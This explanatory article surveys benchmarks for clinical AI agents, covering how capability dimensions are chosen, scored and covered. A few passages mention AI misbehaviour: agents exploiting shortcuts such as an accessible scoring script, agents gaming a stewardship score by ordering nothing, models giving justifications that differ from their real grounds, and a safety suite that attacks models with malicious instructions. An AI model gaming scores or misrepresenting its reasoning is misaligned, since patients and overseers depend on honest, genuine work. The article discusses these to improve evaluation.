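# Benchmarks for clinical AI agents organised by capability: how they are designed, scored and checked

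## What a clinical agent is and what a benchmark of one tests

A clinical agent is a language model that pursues a medical task over several steps, choosing actions and using their results. Most actions are requests to other software, such as a search in a patient's record, a dose calculation, or a closer view of one corner of an X-ray. *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025) defines a benchmark as a standardized test, usually a fixed set of problems with a scoring method, that lets people compare AI systems consistently.

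Medical AI had benchmarks well before it had agents. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) describes the older form as a fixed input, a single response and a reference answer, which the scorer treats as correct. In MedQA, for example, a collection of medical exam questions, the model reads a short description of a patient and picks an answer. By January 2025, *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) already described MedQA as saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to separate them. Stanford HAI likens relying on high exam scores to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules, and cites a review in the medical journal JAMA in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data.

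### One request, five steps

Jiang and colleagues use pneumonia to show what an agent does beyond what a chatbot does. A chatbot can explain how hospitals treat pneumonia caught outside the hospital. An agent preparing one patient's treatment would calculate the patient's risk scores, check for allergies and drug interactions, consider earlier culture results and local patterns of antibiotic resistance, and queue the orders for a physician to review and sign.

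A smaller request, invented here but modelled on one of their task types, shows how such a task works. A hospital doctor types, "Check Maria Keller's latest potassium. If it is under 3.5, order oral replacement by our usual rule." The hospital's rule is 10 milliequivalents (mEq, the unit for such doses) for every 0.1 that the blood level is below 3.5.

1. The agent searches the record system for the name and date of birth. One match comes back, with a record number.
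2. It asks for the potassium results under that number. Five values come back, oldest first. The newest, from 6:40 this morning, is 3.2. An agent that took the top line instead would get a normal 4.1 from March and stop, wrongly.
3. It works out the dose. The level is 0.3 too low, so the rule gives 30 mEq.
4. It looks through the active medication orders and finds no potassium among them. If a colleague had ordered the same dose an hour ago, a second order would double it.
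5. It submits the order and tells the doctor what it found and what it ordered.

An exam question on the same case would give the potassium value and the rule and ask for the dose, which is only step 3. In the other steps the agent has to find out what it needs, and each step depends on the one before. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, sees the main danger in this chain. When a chatbot hallucinates (presents something as fact without support in the data or in medical knowledge), the result is one bad output, but an agent can act on the error and carry it into later queries and orders. In the Keller case, a misread date at step 2 leaves the patient without potassium, and the closing message to the doctor may still look normal.

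The record system in the example is an electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's notes, results, orders and medications. Programs read and write it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). The eCQI Resource Center's *FHIR*, a US government glossary entry, describes it as an open-source standard for exchanging healthcare information electronically. FHIR gives each kind of entry a fixed format, such as "Observation" for a potassium result or "MedicationRequest" for a drug order. The agent reads entries with GET requests at steps 1, 2 and 4 and writes a new one with a POST request at step 5. Each of these is a tool call, in which the agent sends a request with arguments to an outside program and gets a result back. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions and the results it saw during one task.

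The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into requests, runs them and feeds the replies back. It also supplies context and tools and keeps state. Kantor writes that the harness "does not itself reason, but it strongly shapes what the model can ...". Jiang and colleagues, for example, ran a dozen models in one simple harness with nine record functions and a limit of eight rounds per task. Google's Gemini models tended to wrap their calls in an extra code block, which the team removed before parsing. Otherwise, sound calls might have counted as failures. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, even where a leaderboard lists only the model.

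Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as an agent. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* strictly requires a system to plan towards a goal, keep context or memory, select actions, evaluate the results and adapt. Using external tools or a multi-step pipeline is not enough. A script that always fetches the potassium value, runs the calculator and fills in the same form would therefore not qualify. Ardic (2026), a short review of clinical agents, also requires planning, tool interaction and adaptation to intermediate results, but does not treat memory as essential. Adaptation matters most for testing, because a test in which no result changes the next step cannot distinguish an agent from a script.

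### What the scorer looks at

A benchmark task consists of a request, the data it concerns and a rule for success. For the Keller request, the reference answer is an order for 30 mEq of oral potassium in the right patient's record. Checking that order gives an outcome score, which rates the final answer or the final state of the record. If two agents both place the correct order but only one of them did step 4, they get the same outcome score. A process score, which the scorer computes from the trajectory, could distinguish them.

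How much this matters depends on the task. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe a patient who arrives in an emergency department with abdominal pain. The history guides the laboratory tests, and those guide imaging and treatment. They argue that a correct diagnosis after excessive or badly ordered tests is not clinically equivalent to the same diagnosis after an efficient workup. They also point out that several different paths can be safe, which makes it hard to write down one correct trajectory. The final answer can also be open. The Keller request has a single right dose because the hospital supplied a rule, but many clinical decisions have no such rule. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* argues that different lines of reasoning may reasonably end in different decisions, but that scorers should accept a divergent answer only if its reasoning fits the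 evidence and is safe.

### Three settings for a test

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts sixteen medical benchmarks, including itself, into three settings according to how the system being tested interacts with its surroundings.

In static question answering, the prompt contains everything needed, and the scorer marks one answer. MedQA is the standard example. Such tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. Failures are fairly easy to interpret, because a model that chooses the wrong drug when given all the facts has a gap in knowledge or reasoning. But these tests don't measure whether a model can find the facts itself. A model could answer every potassium question correctly and still fail to check for a duplicate order.

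Simulated conversation restores part of that search. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) has the model under test play a doctor who must question a simulated patient and request test results before making a diagnosis. When the researchers converted MedQA problems into this form, diagnostic accuracy could drop to below a tenth of its original level. The models date from 2024, so the size of the drop is out of date, but the comparison is still instructive because the underlying medical problems were the same. The weak point of the setting is that another language model plays the patient, and a real patient may be vaguer, more frightened or less cooperative. The model also gives its diagnosis in conversation, so there is no order in a record to check. The boundary between simulated conversations and static tests is somewhat blurred. Liu and colleagues class HealthBench, a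 set of health conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians, as a simulated conversation, although the model responds to a conversation supplied in advance and no simulated patient replies.

An executable environment is a working copy of a clinical system or data store in which the agent's actions have effects. The Keller request belongs in this group. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a recent example, agents use FHIR to work in an EHR on cases based on real consultations, and the scorer then checks their actions against the state of the record. MedAgentBench, the source of the potassium task, was more limited in its original 2025 tests. It sent only the agents' GET requests to its server and checked the content of their POST requests by rule, because restarting the environment for each task would have taken about 90 seconds. The environment can also be something other than a record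 system. In one group of HealthAgentBench tasks, the agent gets a folder with a patient's chest X-rays and a draft report containing planted errors, and must hand in a corrected report.

This third setting is the closest to real clinical work, and it exposes mechanical failures that the other two cannot, such as an order with the wrong code or a search that misses half the results. However, failures are harder to explain. If no potassium order appears for Maria Keller, the agent may have misunderstood the rule, misread a date, sent a malformed request or run out of rounds, and a pass/fail mark doesn't distinguish between these causes. The environment is also still a copy, so the agent's orders don't change any patient's potassium. Ardic notes that most evidence on clinical agents comes from technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective evaluation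 in routine care.

### Why report by capability

Whatever the setting, the simplest result to publish is one number, the share of tasks that the agent passed. Liu and colleagues tested six agents on 75 tasks in autumn 2026. The best, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, passed 57.3%. Behind it OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 tied exactly, at 38 tasks each. Broken down by type of task, the tie looks like this:

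| Type of task | Tasks | Passed by GPT-6 Astra | Passed by Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting chest X-ray reports | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Classifying abnormalities in chest CT scans | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Answering questions on knee MRI scans | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Marking tumor areas on pathology slides | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Picking out the slides that contain tumor | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Finding errors planted in patient data | 8 | 3 | 1 |
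| Clinical calculations from patient records | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Predicting new diagnoses | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Predicting cancer survival | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 75 | 38 | 38 |

A hospital that wants an agent to answer questions from its records cares about the calculation row, where the two agents' scores differ widely. One that wants help with MRI scans should probably take neither agent. The overall pass rate shows neither of these facts, and it depends on a mix of tasks that no hospital chose. Of the 75 tasks, 50 involve images, so they carry two-thirds of the weight. The overall rate is not much more useful to developers. If a new version passes 41 tasks and the old one passed 38, they know that something improved but not what to work on next.

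Each row covers few tasks, though, and each agent had one attempt per task, so a gap of three tasks in ten can easily arise by chance. In an older and larger test, on the 300 tasks of MedAgentBench, Jiang and colleagues measured overall success rates of 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 62% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o led by 72% to 53% on requests that only asked for information, but Gemini led by 71% to 56% on requests that required an action, such as recording a value or placing an order. Newer models have since replaced both, but a buyer at the time who chose by the overall rate would have picked the weaker model for requests that required an action.

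A capability dimension is a named group of tasks meant to test one ability and reported with its own score. An agent's capability profile is the set of its scores across all of a benchmark's dimensions. The rows in the table above are jobs, and each job draws on several abilities. Finding planted errors in patient data, for example, takes database queries, enough physiology to recognise an impossible value, and the persistence to go through eight tables. A low score in that row is a reason for a hospital not to hand over that job. A low score on a dimension called "numerical analysis" is supposed to help the hospital judge the agent on every job that involves numbers, including jobs the benchmark never tried, and to show the developer which ability to repair. It can do this only if the tasks mostly test the ability they are named for. If they mostly test something else, the profile will mislead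 readers more than a plain list of jobs would, because readers will apply its scores to jobs where they don't hold.

ClinicalAgent Bench is an early benchmark built around such dimensions. Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2024; final version at ACL 2025) introduced it in *REFLECTOOL*, together with an agent of their own. They argued that existing clinical agents served a single clinical scenario and failed beyond it. The benchmark has 18 tasks in five dimensions: knowledge and reasoning, multimodal input (images alongside text), numerical analysis, data understanding, and trustworthiness. Each task is a whole set of questions of one type, so the term is broader here than in HealthAgentBench. Agents can also use a set of clinical software tools. Liu and colleagues nevertheless classify the benchmark as static question answering, because each question comes with its context and the tools only help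 to answer it. That is a little harsh, since choosing a tool and using its result is much of what separates an agent from a chatbot. But the classification does reflect a limit of the design, because an agent that gives a wrong answer about Maria Keller's potassium has no way to place a wrong order.

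## Choosing the capability dimensions

Liao and colleagues did not start from a theory of clinical ability. They went through public medical benchmarks and sorted them by what each would require of a medical agent. The result was the five dimensions of ClinicalAgent Bench:

| Dimension | What the agent has to do | What the label names |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | Apply medical knowledge to a question, as a doctor does with a described case | A mental skill |
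| Multimodal input | Interpret a medical image together with a question about it | A type of input |
| Numerical analysis | Work out a figure from a formula or from the values in patient records | An operation |
| Data understanding | Find and combine information in clinical text, sometimes across several documents | A text-processing job |
| Trustworthiness | Answer without hallucinating | A property of any answer |

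The categories in the right-hand column overlap. For example, a question about how much a tumor has grown between two CT scans requires image reading, a calculation and some knowledge of tumors, but whoever classifies it has to pick one category. If they choose multimodal input, an agent that measures both scans correctly but then divides wrongly gets a lower score for images.

Trustworthiness can't be tested separately from other capabilities, because any test of it, such as a test for hallucination, has to use exam questions, images or records. An agent that reads records poorly may therefore look untrustworthy mainly for that reason.

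The mixture can still be defended on practical grounds, because each of the other four labels corresponds to a part that a developer can change: the model's medical training, the image reader, the calculator or database tool, or the search through long documents. A tidier scheme might be less useful for deciding what to fix.

Sorting existing datasets also limits the dimensions to those somebody has already collected data for, which is harder to defend. This limit may be why ClinicalAgent Bench has no dimension for changing a record.

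### Tracks and scenarios

*MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025), part of a Chinese benchmark series from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, first divides its tests by the type of system being tested. Text models, multimodal models and agents each have a separate set of tests, called a track, and each track has its own dimensions.

| Track | Datasets | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
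| Text models | 36 | Language understanding; language generation; knowledge questions; complex reasoning; safety and ethics |
| Multimodal models | 10 | Visual perception and text extraction; reasoning across image and text; clinical decision support |
| Agents | 14 | Planning; tools and program interfaces; recognising intent and adapting to roles; long context; collaboration between agents; safety and resistance to attack |

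*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) kept the three tracks, now with 59 datasets, and added four executable environments, for a total of 63 tasks. In DataAgent the model queries clinical databases over several rounds, in RAGAgent it searches a medical knowledge base and cites what it used, and in DeepResearch it writes a research report from the literature. SafetyAgent attacks the model with malicious instructions, dangerous tool commands and attempts to extract private data.

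The agent track of v4 had one dataset on database operations and two on safety. None of the three is in the v5 agent track, and DataAgent and SafetyAgent now test much of what they covered. The move makes sense, because Ding and colleagues warn that high scores on the agent track show broad responsiveness in interaction and do not establish that a model can carry out a specific operation. The text track of v5 tests safety with multiple-choice questions on regulations and ethics, and a model could answer all of these correctly and still run a harmful command when an attacker words the request cleverly.

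Separate tracks also let a benchmark test the same task with different kinds of input. The text and multimodal tracks of MedBench v5 both include differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. A model that does this well from text but badly with images probably has a problem with images, though the gap could also come from differences between the cases in the two tracks.

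MedBench has no separate dimension for numerical tasks. Ding and colleagues put risk scores such as APACHE II, which measures the severity of illness in intensive care, under complex reasoning, and the calculation of insurance payments under language understanding. In ClinicalAgent Bench, both would presumably count as numerical analysis. A developer who sees a weak result for language understanding in a MedBench profile could therefore work on reading comprehension when the model's problem is calculating insurance payments.

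To handle the overlap, *CliMedBench* (Ouyang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), another Chinese benchmark, labels each test by the person involved (a radiographer, pharmacist, patient, medical student or specialist doctor), the clinical scenario (one of 14) and the ability evaluated. The abilities are question answering, knowledge application, reasoning, information retrieval, summarization, hallucination and toxicity. The 33,735 questions come mainly from hospital records, but also from exams, guidelines and textbooks.

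Four of the scenarios follow a hospital stay: choosing examinations, making the diagnosis, planning treatment and giving discharge instructions. All four count towards one ability, clinical question answering. Averaged over the four, GPT-4 scored about 85 and the older ChatGPT model about 83, so on the ability they look nearly equal. By scenario they do not:

| Stage of the hospital stay | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
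|---|---|---|
| Choosing examinations | 68.4 | 86.3 |
| Diagnosis | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Treatment | 87.8 | 76.8 |
| Discharge instructions | 84.6 | 70.6 |

Both models are long obsolete, but a hospital that wanted help ordering tests would have needed the scenario scores. Ouyang and colleagues could report those scores because they had kept both labels.

They also separated hallucination from ignorance more cleanly. Their false-information test draws on the same source as their basic knowledge test but adds an erroneous reference to the question. Average accuracy across eleven models fell from 47.3% on the basic test to 8.3% on the false-information test, and GPT-4's fell from 70.8% to 25.0%. Because the medical content was comparable, missing knowledge can explain little of the drop, which came mainly from models answering as if the false statement were true.

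Similar labels can cover different tasks. "Information retrieval" in CliMedBench means extracting keywords from a text in the prompt, whereas the retrieval tasks in MedBench v5 require the model to write queries to outside sources. Some papers are also inconsistent about the number of dimensions. Ouyang and colleagues give seven in their abstract and six in their conclusion, and Ding and colleagues list 13 for the three tracks in a table but name 14 in the text. These slips are harmless in themselves, but they may mean that the teams collected datasets first and grouped them later. If so, readers should look at the list of tasks before trusting any label.

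### Workflow, modality and format

A benchmark can also report scores by workflow instead of by ability, as HealthAgentBench does with its groups of clinical jobs. MedBench v4 could do the same, because Ding and colleagues matched each text dataset to one or more application scenarios, such as prescription auditing or structuring medical records, in a framework from China's National Health Commission. Hospital staff can read such scores easily, but they can't tell from a low score what caused it.

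Division by data modality sorts tasks by the type of input the agent receives (free text, tables or images). People rarely disagree about this classification, since anyone can see whether a task contains an image. But tasks with the same type of input can have very little else in common. The multimodal track of MedBench v5 includes both copying text from an image of a report and comparing three-dimensional scans from several dates. MedBench v5 rightly puts these two tasks in different dimensions, because a single average over both would be almost meaningless.

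Reviews of the field tend to divide it by test format. In *Evaluating large language models and agents in healthcare*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 256 studies and grouped the tasks into closed-ended questions, open-ended questions, image processing, and work in which an agent handles several kinds of task. This grouping helps whoever scores the answers, because a multiple-choice question needs only an answer key, while a free-text summary needs a judge. A hospital learns little from it, since no clinical job consists of closed-ended questions. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* proposes three layers of evaluation: task and agentic performance, clinical integration and governance, and the use of a language model as judge. The third is a scoring method, so it cannot serve as a dimension in an agent's capability profile.

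### Where tool use belongs

ClinicalAgent Bench lets the agent call tools, but no dimension scores the calls themselves. This fits clinical work, where a database query is only a means to an answer, and it lets researchers measure the tools' effect by running the same tasks with and without them. The drawback is that a malformed call counts as a wrong answer in the task's dimension. If the agent sends a calculator its arguments in the wrong order, for example, a developer may wrongly conclude that it is weak at numerical analysis.

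MedBench makes tool use a dimension. In v4, Ding and colleagues test it with three datasets, which cover retrieving outside knowledge, calling clinical program interfaces and operating databases. MedBench v5 has two datasets for it, and a language model judges the queries and calls that the agent writes. Chen and colleagues also treat tool use as a dimension specific to agents. A separate score makes it easy to spot an agent that picks the wrong function or leaves out a required parameter. But the agent must also read the result correctly. In the request about Maria Keller's potassium, an agent that asked for her results correctly but read the oldest value as the newest would get full marks on a test that ends with the call.

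Other benchmarks, such as MedAgentBench, are entirely about acting through tools. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, classes MedAgentBench as based on clinical practice rather than on medical knowledge alone. A "tool use" dimension would not distinguish between MedAgentBench's tasks, because they all need tools. Its results need to be divided another way, such as by whether a task requests information or action. The four environments of MedBench v5 also centre on acting through tools, so tool use appears in two places in that benchmark.

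A general benchmark of clinical abilities would probably work best with tools available in every task and tool calls scored from each trajectory. The developer can then see whether calls fail more often with images or with databases, which a separate set of tool exercises can't show.

### Scoring the way an agent works

Most of the dimensions so far rate the agent's final output. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (PLOS Medicine, July 2026) want benchmarks to also rate the steps the agent takes to get there, on three further dimensions. Action appropriateness is whether the agent takes clinically sensible actions at the right point in the workflow. Process safety is whether it avoids unsafe steps, such as an invasive investigation without good reason, a missed check for warning signs, or a treatment recommendation made without looking for contraindications (reasons why this patient must not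 have the treatment). Resource stewardship is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures, referrals and costs.

The article's abstract lists the first of these as "clinical reasoning", which implies a different test. A scorer can see an action in the trajectory but has to infer the reasoning behind it. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* favours rating the reasoning, or at least the part shown to the clinician, alongside the decision and the patient's outcome. Clinicians do need explanations they can check, but an explanation is weaker evidence of how the agent reached its decision than its actions are, because a model can write a good justification for a choice it made on other grounds.

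The proposal needs no new groups of tasks, because a scorer can compute all three process scores from the trajectory of an existing task, such as one that already counts towards numerical analysis. It does need a reference for each case, which takes considerable work to build. Several routes may be safe, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want each case to come with a range of acceptable practice, drawn from guidelines, expert consensus, simulated encounters and, where suitable, observed care. Panels from several specialties would set the limits and revise them as medicine changes. The agent also needs a simulated clinic that can respond to whatever it orders.

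They also warn about agents that learn to raise the score without helping anyone. Resource stewardship seems especially vulnerable to this, since an agent can avoid waste by ordering nothing. The right standard also depends on the agent's role. The article suggests that at a tumor board, where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment, agents may be most useful for finding relevant trials, off-label treatments and further evidence. A stewardship score that counted every extra suggestion as waste would mark agents down for finding these.

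The process audit in MedBench v5 checks whether a model notices missing information, asks useful questions, spots contradictions, revises its diagnosis, and bases its conclusion on the evidence. Ding and colleagues took five cases from each of 18 datasets and wrote eight versions of each case, with information withheld, contradicted or delayed in different combinations. This produced 720 scenarios from only 90 underlying cases, 15 of which come from the multimodal track. On these 15, GPT-5.5 settled on a diagnosis too early in 40% of the unaltered versions and in none of the versions with all three changes. The team suggests that an open contradiction can make a model more cautious. That may be right, but with so few cases and so many comparisons, chance is hard to rule out.

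Dividing a fixed set of tasks among more dimensions also makes each dimension's score less precise. For an agent that passes about half its tasks, the 95% margin of error on a score from *n* independent tasks is roughly 100/√*n* percentage points. A benchmark with 300 tasks in five equal dimensions has 60 tasks in each, which gives a margin of about 13 points. With 15 dimensions, each has 20 tasks and the margin is about 22 points, larger than most differences anyone would want to report.

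The choice of dimensions can also change the ranking. In v4, Ding and colleagues compute the overall score as the average of the dimension scores. Collaboration between agents has only one dataset, which therefore counts for a sixth of the agent-track score, while each of the four planning datasets counts for a twenty-fourth. In v5 they average over datasets instead, so each of the 11 in the agent track counts equally. An agent that is unusually good at collaboration would score lower relative to other agents under the new rule, even with the same results on every dataset.

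### One task under six schemes

An invented case shows how much the choice of capability dimensions matters. A doctor asks whether a man with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, can take a certain blood thinner. The hospital's guideline is to avoid the drug in patients of Child-Pugh class B or worse. The Child-Pugh score rates the liver on five signs, each worth one to three points. A total of 5 or 6 is class A, and 7 to 9 is class B.

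The doctor supplies three of the signs, all normal and worth 1 point each. The agent has to find the other two. Last week's ultrasound report shows a little fluid in the abdomen, which is worth 2 points. The newest blood level of albumin, a protein made by the liver, is 3.1 grams per decilitre, also worth 2 points. The total is 7, so the patient is in class B and the agent should advise against the drug.

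Suppose the agent retrieves last year's albumin value of 3.9 instead, which is worth only 1 point. It adds the points correctly, gets 6, and recommends the drug.

| Scheme | Where the task goes | How the mistake appears |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalAgent Bench | Numerical analysis, most likely; the scan report alone would be data understanding, the advice knowledge and reasoning | Weak numerical analysis, although the sum was right |
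| MedBench v5 | In pieces: reading the report under language understanding, the newest albumin value under DataAgent, the risk score under complex reasoning | A failed query in DataAgent; the other two pieces pass |
| CliMedBench | Treatment stage of a hospital stay, clinical question answering | Not at all, because the question would supply the albumin value; only a wrong choice of answer counts |
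| By workflow | Medication review | Wrong advice, cause unknown |
| By data modality | Text and record data, no image | A failure on record data |
| Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues | Process scores from the trajectory | An unsafe process, because the agent did not check the contraindication against current data |

The MedBench row comes closest to the actual error, but it splits the task into three parts, and none of them tests whether the agent carries the right albumin value from the query into the score. An agent could pass all three and still give the doctor the wrong score.

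Other mistakes would affect different scores. If the agent never looks up the albumin, assumes that it is low and correctly advises against the drug, it would pass every scheme that scores only the final advice. The omission would lower its process safety score, and might lower its trustworthiness score if it states the assumed value as fact. If the agent orders a second ultrasound before giving the right advice, only its resource stewardship score would fall. If it had to look at the ultrasound images themselves, the task would probably move to multimodal input in ClinicalAgent Bench and to the multimodal track in MedBench, although most of the work would stay the same.

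### Criteria for choosing

Choosing capability dimensions starts with the decision that the scores should support. A benchmark can serve both hospitals and developers if its builders label every task by job and by the abilities it requires, much as Ouyang and colleagues did. The extra labels take some expert time but require no extra tasks.

A set of labels works best when it follows a single principle. For example, the main groups could be abilities, with the type of input as a second label. Trustworthiness and process safety work better as scores on every task where they apply than as separate groups.

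A capability dimension is worth scoring separately only if an agent can do well on it and badly on related dimensions. Benchmark builders can test this with pairs of tasks that differ in one respect, such as the same question with and without a false statement, the same finding as an image and as a written report, or the same calculation when the values are supplied and when the agent must fetch them. If the score gap within pairs is much larger for some agents than for others, the separate dimension adds information. If the gap is about the same for all agents, the builders can merge the two dimensions to get a more precise score.

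The definitions need testing before anyone collects data at scale. Two clinicians could independently assign the same dozen tasks, similar to the liver case, to capability dimensions and write down what would count as failure on each task. Users of the benchmark will misread the scores wherever the clinicians disagree.

The choice of process dimensions should depend on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that only summarises records can't order an unnecessary scan, so scoring its stewardship would be wasted effort. An agent that places orders needs a process safety score, even if the money for it has to come from another dimension's budget.

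## Selecting tasks that cover clinical work

Once benchmark builders have chosen their dimensions, they need tasks for each one. They can collect existing datasets, as Liao and colleagues did for ClinicalAgent Bench, or build tasks around the jobs clinicians do, which is roughly how Liu and colleagues made HealthAgentBench.

### Sorting existing datasets

Liao and colleagues' knowledge and reasoning category contains MedQA, the general exam collection MMLU, and two sets of questions about biomedical research, PubMedQA and BioASQ. Their numerical analysis category contains a set of medical calculations and three sets of questions that the agent answers from a database of records. Some of the database questions have no answer in the data, so the team moved these to the trustworthiness category, where the correct answer is a blank.

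They sampled from very large datasets. OmniMedVQA, a collection of questions about medical images, has 127,995 question-answer pairs, and they drew 1,000 at random while keeping each part's share of the total. They also made LongHealthQA harder. It has 400 questions about 20 fictional patients, and they added other patients' files until the agent had more than 22,000 tokens (word fragments) of text to search.

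This procedure takes little work because the questions and answers already exist. Results are also easy to compare with the scores other teams have published on the same datasets, although changes like the extra files in LongHealthQA weaken the comparison.

The drawback is that each dataset keeps its original purpose. MedQA's questions are still exam questions, not clinical work, when they are part of an agent benchmark. Other datasets are closer to practice. The questions in EHRSQL, one of the database sets, come from 222 hospital staff, including nurses and administrators. But a nurse who asks for a patient's last three potassium values usually needs them to make a decision, and the dataset contains only the question. Liao and colleagues concede that their 18 tasks may not capture the complexity of real clinical situations and that the benchmark needs regular updates.

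### Starting from clinical workflows

Liu and colleagues put every candidate task through four stages. In the selection stage, a task must meet four criteria. First, it must need several steps, so that no single prompt could solve it. A chest CT with hundreds of slices qualifies because the agent has to open the scan and search it. Second, the task must belong to a real clinical workflow and use real patient records or images, though the team may alter them. Third, it should widen the range of data and outputs in the suite. Fourth, the scorer must be able to verify the result, and guessing should rarely succeed. A single yes/no question is too easy to guess, so the team bundles several questions into one task and requires every answer to be right.

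HealthAgentBench draws its tasks from two sources. One is existing benchmarks, which narrows the contrast with ClinicalAgent Bench, though the two use those benchmarks differently. EHRSHOT, for example, is a benchmark for human researchers who build models that predict diagnoses from patient records. In HealthAgentBench, the agent does the researcher's work. It explores the database, chooses a method, trains a model and submits predictions for new patients. The other source is patient data that the team turns into new tasks. To test data auditing, the team planted errors such as impossible blood values in MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records with names removed.

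Six design principles govern how the team builds each task:

- The agent works in a terminal, a text command line from which it can open any file format and run analysis software. The team chose this for testing and expects clinicians to use something friendlier.
- Each category has few tasks, typically 5 to 15, which cover different diseases and levels of difficulty.
- The data reach the agent in whatever way the source's licence allows. Some are public and others require credentials.
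- The answers and the scoring code stay where the agent can't reach them. Where possible, neutral file names hide the origin of the data, and the agent has no web access.
- The instructions state what to hand in and leave the method to the agent.
- Each category has its own pass/fail rule. For a CT scan every label must be right, while a prediction model must do at least as well as a reference model.

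After building a task, the team runs several leading agents on it and reads the transcripts, with some help from a language model. They redesign the task if an agent has found a shortcut, such as an accessible scoring script, or if more than one answer is reasonable. Finally, they discard any category in which every agent passes every task.

The check for shortcuts is worth copying. Discarding easy categories is more questionable, because it changes what the pass rate means. If a team builds twelve categories and drops the three that agents have mastered, every agent's pass rate falls, though no agent has become worse. The pass rate in HealthAgentBench therefore doesn't estimate the share of clinical work that an agent can do. Hospitals might care most about the discarded categories, since those are the jobs that agents already do reliably. The builders could easily publish a list of them.

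The results for all six agents, with the cost of each full run, were:

| Agent | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 43 | 57.3% | $354 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 50.7% | $284 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 50.7% | $136 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 | 41.3% | $120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34.7% | $189 |
| Opus 5 | 24 | 32.0% | $505 |

Opus 5 cost the most and passed the fewest tasks. Its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 19 more tasks and cost about 30% less. All six did fairly well at building prediction models but badly at reading CT and MRI scans.

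### Building a coverage table

Liu and colleagues sort their nine categories into four workflow groups. Diagnosis covers correcting chest X-ray reports, classifying CT scans and answering questions about knee MRI scans. Specimen assessment covers the two pathology categories, marking tumor areas and picking out slides with tumor. Research covers predicting new diagnoses and predicting cancer survival. Data management covers searching for planted errors and doing clinical calculations. The data come in six types: text, structured records, X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and pathology slides.

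A coverage table shows which workflows a benchmark tests with which types of data, which a summary such as "four workflows and six types of data" does not. Its rows are workflows, its columns are the types of raw data that the agent has to open, and each cell holds the number of tasks. The table below covers HealthAgentBench. It has seven rows rather than four because the team uses seven workflow labels when comparing benchmarks with each other. Sixteen tasks use two types of data, so they appear twice.

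| Workflow | Text | Structured records | X-ray | CT | MRI | Pathology slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Specimen assessment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Research | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data management | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Communication and documentation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Administration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

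Only 8 of the 42 cells contain tasks. The most surprising empty cell is diagnosis from structured records, because diagnosing patients from laboratory results and vital signs is everyday hospital work. The tasks on new diagnoses come closest, but in those the agent builds a statistical model for thousands of patients rather than diagnosing an individual one.

Some empty cells match no real job, such as handling an insurance appeal by looking at raw pathology slides. Clinicians can go through the empty cells and strike these out. The builders can then fill the remaining ones, or at least tell users about them.

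Full cells need checking too, because their tasks may share material. All 14 data-management tasks use the same small public extract of MIMIC-IV. Five of the six calculation tasks split 51 questions among them, and the sixth repeats all 51. The eight auditing tasks form four pairs. The tasks in each pair use the same data and planted errors, and differ only in whether the instructions name the kinds of error to look for. These pairs are useful for measuring the effect of a hint, but they add little coverage. A second number in each cell, counting distinct patients or questions, would show the overlap.

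The same approach works for the field as a whole. Liu and colleagues assigned workflow labels to 16 benchmarks, seven of which have executable environments. Counting their labels gives this picture:

| Workflow | Benchmarks (of 16) | With an executable environment (of 7) | ClinicalAgent Bench | HealthAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 11 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Communication and documentation | 8 | 1 | No | No |
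| Research | 6 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Treatment | 5 | 2 | No | No |
| Data management | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Specimen assessment | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Administration | 1 | 1 | No | No |

None of the five benchmarks with a treatment label takes images as input. Doctors often decide on treatment after looking at a scan, so this is probably the largest gap in the list.

HealthAgentBench gives ClinicalAgent Bench, a competitor, two labels: diagnosis and data management. Some of its classification rules favour HealthAgentBench itself. Its "specimen assessment" label applies to no other benchmark. If the team had filed its pathology tasks under diagnosis, which would also have been reasonable, HealthAgentBench would have had three labels, behind two other benchmarks with four. The rule for counting image types also favours HealthAgentBench. Liao and colleagues count 12 kinds of medical image in ClinicalAgent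 Bench, while Liu and colleagues count only one, two-dimensional images. The stricter count is defensible, because searching a whole CT scan is much harder than answering a question about one picture.

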